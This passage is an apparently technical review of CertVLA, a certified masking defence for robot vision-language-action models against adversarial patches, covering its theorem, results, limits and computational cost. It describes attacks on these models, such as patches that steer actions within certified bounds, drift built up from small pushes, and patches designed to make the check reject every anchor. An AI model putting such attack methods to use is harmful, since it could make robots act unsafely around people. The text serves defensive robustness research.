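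Dividing by Q_ij is necessary because some masks change the action more than others even without an attack. Hiding the gripper may change it a lot, while hiding an empty corner should change almost nothing.

Suppose the action is a forward movement of the gripper. The model outputs a movement of 2.0 centimetres with mask 3 and 2.3 centimetres with masks 3 and 8. If Q for this pair is 0.2 centimetres, the score is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. With τ = 1.8, the pair passes, and it would pass with any difference up to 0.36 centimetres.

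The threshold comes from clean episodes. For each one, CertVLA computes

$$\max_t \min_i \max_j z_{ij}(t)$$

The inner maximum is the largest disagreement for a given anchor, the minimum is the smallest such value across anchors, and the outer maximum is the largest result over all moments in the episode. An episode passes if this final value is at most τ. Conformal calibration sets τ so that a new clean episode passes with probability at least 1 − α, if it comes from the same distribution as the calibration episodes.

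The single-query theorem follows from the masks. Suppose CertVLA accepts anchor *i*. Some mask *j* hides the whole patch, so the patch cannot affect the model's prediction A_ij. Because the anchor passed against every choice of second mask, A_i is close to this attack-free prediction, even if mask *i* missed the patch. This holds regardless of the patch's content or how it was produced.

The theorem covers a whole episode by applying this result at every query. If CertVLA accepts an anchor each time, every executed chunk is close to an attack-free prediction for the state the robot has reached. This holds even if the patch moves between queries and the attacker reacts to everything that has happened. Unlike a smoothing certificate, this guarantee does not depend on a confidence level.

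### Results in simulation and on a robot

The table gives CertVLA's average results on LIBERO, in per cent. "Certified" counts episodes in which the robot succeeded and CertVLA accepted an anchor at every query.

| Model | Patch, succeeded | Patch, certified | Texture, succeeded | Texture, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained | 94.00 | 82.50 | 70.25 | 56.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.00 | 94.00 | 78.00 | 76.75 |
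| π0 | 83.50 | 61.75 | 84.00 | 62.50 |
| π0.5 | 90.75 | 76.50 | 94.50 | 88.50 |

CertVLA evaluates a version of OpenVLA retrained on images with two masks, so the OpenVLA row does not describe the standard model. The averages also include some weak results. Under texture attacks on the Long suite, the retrained OpenVLA succeeded in only 37 per cent of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 40 per cent. On the Spatial suite with patches, π0 succeeded in 82 per cent of episodes but had certificates for only 36 per cent.

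These results are far better than the success rates of 12 to 31 per cent that Chen and colleagues measured under textures without a defence. The comparison is only rough, because the two sets of experiments may differ in more than the defence. The theorem covers only textures that fit inside the certified region, so it does not apply when a textured object close to a wrist camera fills much of the image.

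A certificate limited to patches of 38 by 38 pixels excludes many of the more damaging attacks. A patch of that size covers 2.9 per cent of the image, while Xu and colleagues used patches of 50 by 50 pixels, or 5 per cent, and Wang and colleagues used 42 by 42 in simulation. *When Robots Obey the Patch* tested several sizes against an undefended OpenVLA-OFT, using attacks that had no access to the model. Its task success rate fell from 79.75 per cent with a patch covering 3 per cent of the image to 61.5 per cent with 5 per cent coverage and 20.75 per cent with 10 per cent coverage.

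On a real robot running π0.5, the success rate was 90 per cent without a patch, 40 per cent with one, and 60 per cent with the patch and the CertVLA defence. Thirty per cent of the trials were both successful and certified. Each condition had ten trials, so the improvement from 40 to 60 per cent is a difference of two successes. If the defence had no effect, chance would produce an improvement at least that large about a third of the time.

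### From consistent actions to completed tasks

The theorem guarantees that each action agrees with an attack-free prediction, but that prediction can be wrong. Suppose the robot has to pick up a mug and the attacker puts a patch next to it. A 75-pixel mask that hides the patch may also hide the mug. The model may then plan to reach for something else and may keep that plan wherever the second mask is placed, because the mug stays hidden. CertVLA would accept this anchor and certify the wrong action.

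Small permitted differences can add up. In the gripper example, an attacker could push each movement 0.36 centimetres to the same side of the attack-free prediction. Over 30 queries, the pushes would total almost 11 centimetres, although a good policy would correct some of the drift.

CertVLA therefore adds a condition called dual-mask rollout correctness. It requires the robot to complete the task in every defended episode whose actions all stay within the permitted differences from attack-free predictions under two masks. If the condition holds, a certified episode is sure to succeed.

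This last step is logically valid, but nearly all of the difficulty lies in establishing the condition. The theorem proves that the actions agree with attack-free predictions, and the condition assumes that this agreement leads to success. PatchCleanser's condition involves one image and a finite number of mask pairs, whereas CertVLA's covers every sequence of states that the permitted actions could produce, which no number of test episodes can check completely. For a system with known physics, a verifier could try to prove CertVLA's condition with reachable sets, but the analysis would have to include the camera images and a very large network.

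A single certified episode that ends in failure would show that the condition is false. CertVLA's main results cannot reveal such cases because they count certified successes but not certified failures.

Experiments on removing a patch give some reason for doubt. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenVLA-OFT for five chunks (about two seconds) after the patch first had a measurable effect, then removed the patch and let the robot continue. They compared the attack with disturbances that changed the actions by the same amount in random directions. The table gives the share of Long suite episodes in which the robot still completed its task.

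| What happened during the five chunks | Later success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Patch with random content | 95.7% |
| Random action errors, matched in size | 89.9% |
| The same, always in one direction | 87.0% |
| Adversarial patch | 36.2% |

The size of an action error therefore does not determine how much harm it does. CertVLA limits the size of errors, but an attacker can choose the most harmful ones within that limit. Those errors may be much smaller than the ones in this experiment, so the result does not prove that CertVLA's condition fails, but it does mean that a test with random errors could make the condition look safer than it is.

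The experiment also shows that a few uncertified queries can be dangerous, because removing the patch does not put the robot back where it would have been without it. Wu and colleagues trained a recovery policy for robots that still had the patch in view. It succeeded in 47.4 per cent of Long episodes if it took over after one chunk, but in only 20.5 per cent if it took over after five.

### What the certified percentage counts

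CertVLA decides whether to certify an episode while the attack is under way. This soundly establishes that the actions in a completed episode agreed with attack-free predictions. But a 94 per cent certified rate means only that 94 per cent of episodes passed the check and succeeded under the patches tested, and does not guarantee the same rate under other patches.

Another patch could cause CertVLA to reject every anchor, in which case the theorem would still be true but would guarantee nothing about that episode. An attacker who knows the masks could search for such a patch, whereas the test used attack methods designed for undefended models. The certified rate is therefore not a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, so it is not a certificate of return.

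Calibration does not fill this gap. A clean image passes if CertVLA accepts any one of the 25 anchors. With 75-pixel masks spaced 38 pixels apart and a patch of the maximum size, usually only one anchor hides the whole patch. The attacker may be able to make the other 24 fail. If the remaining anchor would also fail on a clean image, CertVLA cannot certify the action.

A stronger check is possible for a single image. If every anchor passes without an attack, CertVLA must accept at least one anchor under any permitted patch, because the anchor that hides the patch gives the same results as before. Extending this to an episode is harder because the accepted action may differ slightly from the clean one, so the robot can reach a different state, where all the anchors would need checking again.

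CertVLA's main experiments use α = 0.5, so calibration guarantees a certificate for only about half of clean episodes. This choice of α does not make half of the certificates false, since the theorem holds for any threshold. Setting α to 0.05 would raise the guaranteed share to 95 per cent, but it would also raise the threshold, so the certificate would allow larger differences from the attack-free prediction.

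The reported rates are surprisingly high for this setting. In 27 of the 32 combinations of model, suite and attack, more than half of the attacked episodes were certified and successful. If these episodes had scored like the clean ones used for calibration, only about half would have passed. There may have been few calibration episodes, which would make the threshold vary by chance, or they may have been harder than the test episodes. It seems unlikely that a patch made the masked predictions agree more. The pass rate for new clean episodes would help explain the high rates.

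### The cost of masking

With 25 masks, there are 25 images with one mask and 300 with two different masks, so a full check can take 325 model evaluations instead of one. OpenVLA-OFT plans eight actions at a time and executes 20 per second, which leaves 0.4 seconds for each set of eight. A full check in that time would require more than 800 evaluations per second. The program can stop once it finds an acceptable anchor, which takes only 25 evaluations if the first one passes, but an attacker can try to make it try every anchor.

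The masks also hide useful content. A 75-by-75 mask covers 11 per cent of the image, almost four times the area of the largest patch it protects against, and two masks can cover 22 per cent. The robot chooses its action from an image with one mask, but the check works only if the model gives sensible outputs with two.

Smaller masks hide less but must be closer together. The table shows some possible designs for a 224-pixel image.

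| Largest patch | Mask width | Masks | Image hidden by one mask | Evaluations for a full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 75 | 25 | 11.2% | 325 |
| 38 | 61 | 64 | 7.4% | 2,080 |
| 38 | 38 | 34,969 | 2.9% | 611 million |
| 50 | 75 | 49 | 11.2% | 1,225 |

In CertVLA's tests with a fixed patch size of 38, using more and smaller masks substantially improved OpenVLA-OFT's success rate and raised the certified rate for both OpenVLA-OFT and π0. With a fixed mask width of 75, both rates fell as the permitted patch size grew. OpenVLA-OFT was more sensitive to large masks than π0, which kept a high success rate across the designs.

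A second camera can make the check require much more computation. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a camera on the robot's wrist, and a patch can appear in both views at unrelated positions. If a defence combined each of 25 masks in one view with each of 25 in the other, it would have 625 combined masks and need about 196,000 evaluations for a full check.

Looking for the patch first takes much less computation than searching over mask pairs. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (November 2026) uses the robot's joint readings to work out where the arm should appear in the image. If the network's visual features do not fit that position, the program finds the parts of the image that contribute most to the mismatch and hides them one at a time, up to a fixed limit. If it finds no mismatch, the robot acts on the full image. The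 method gives no guarantee against a patch that misleads the robot without causing a large mismatch.
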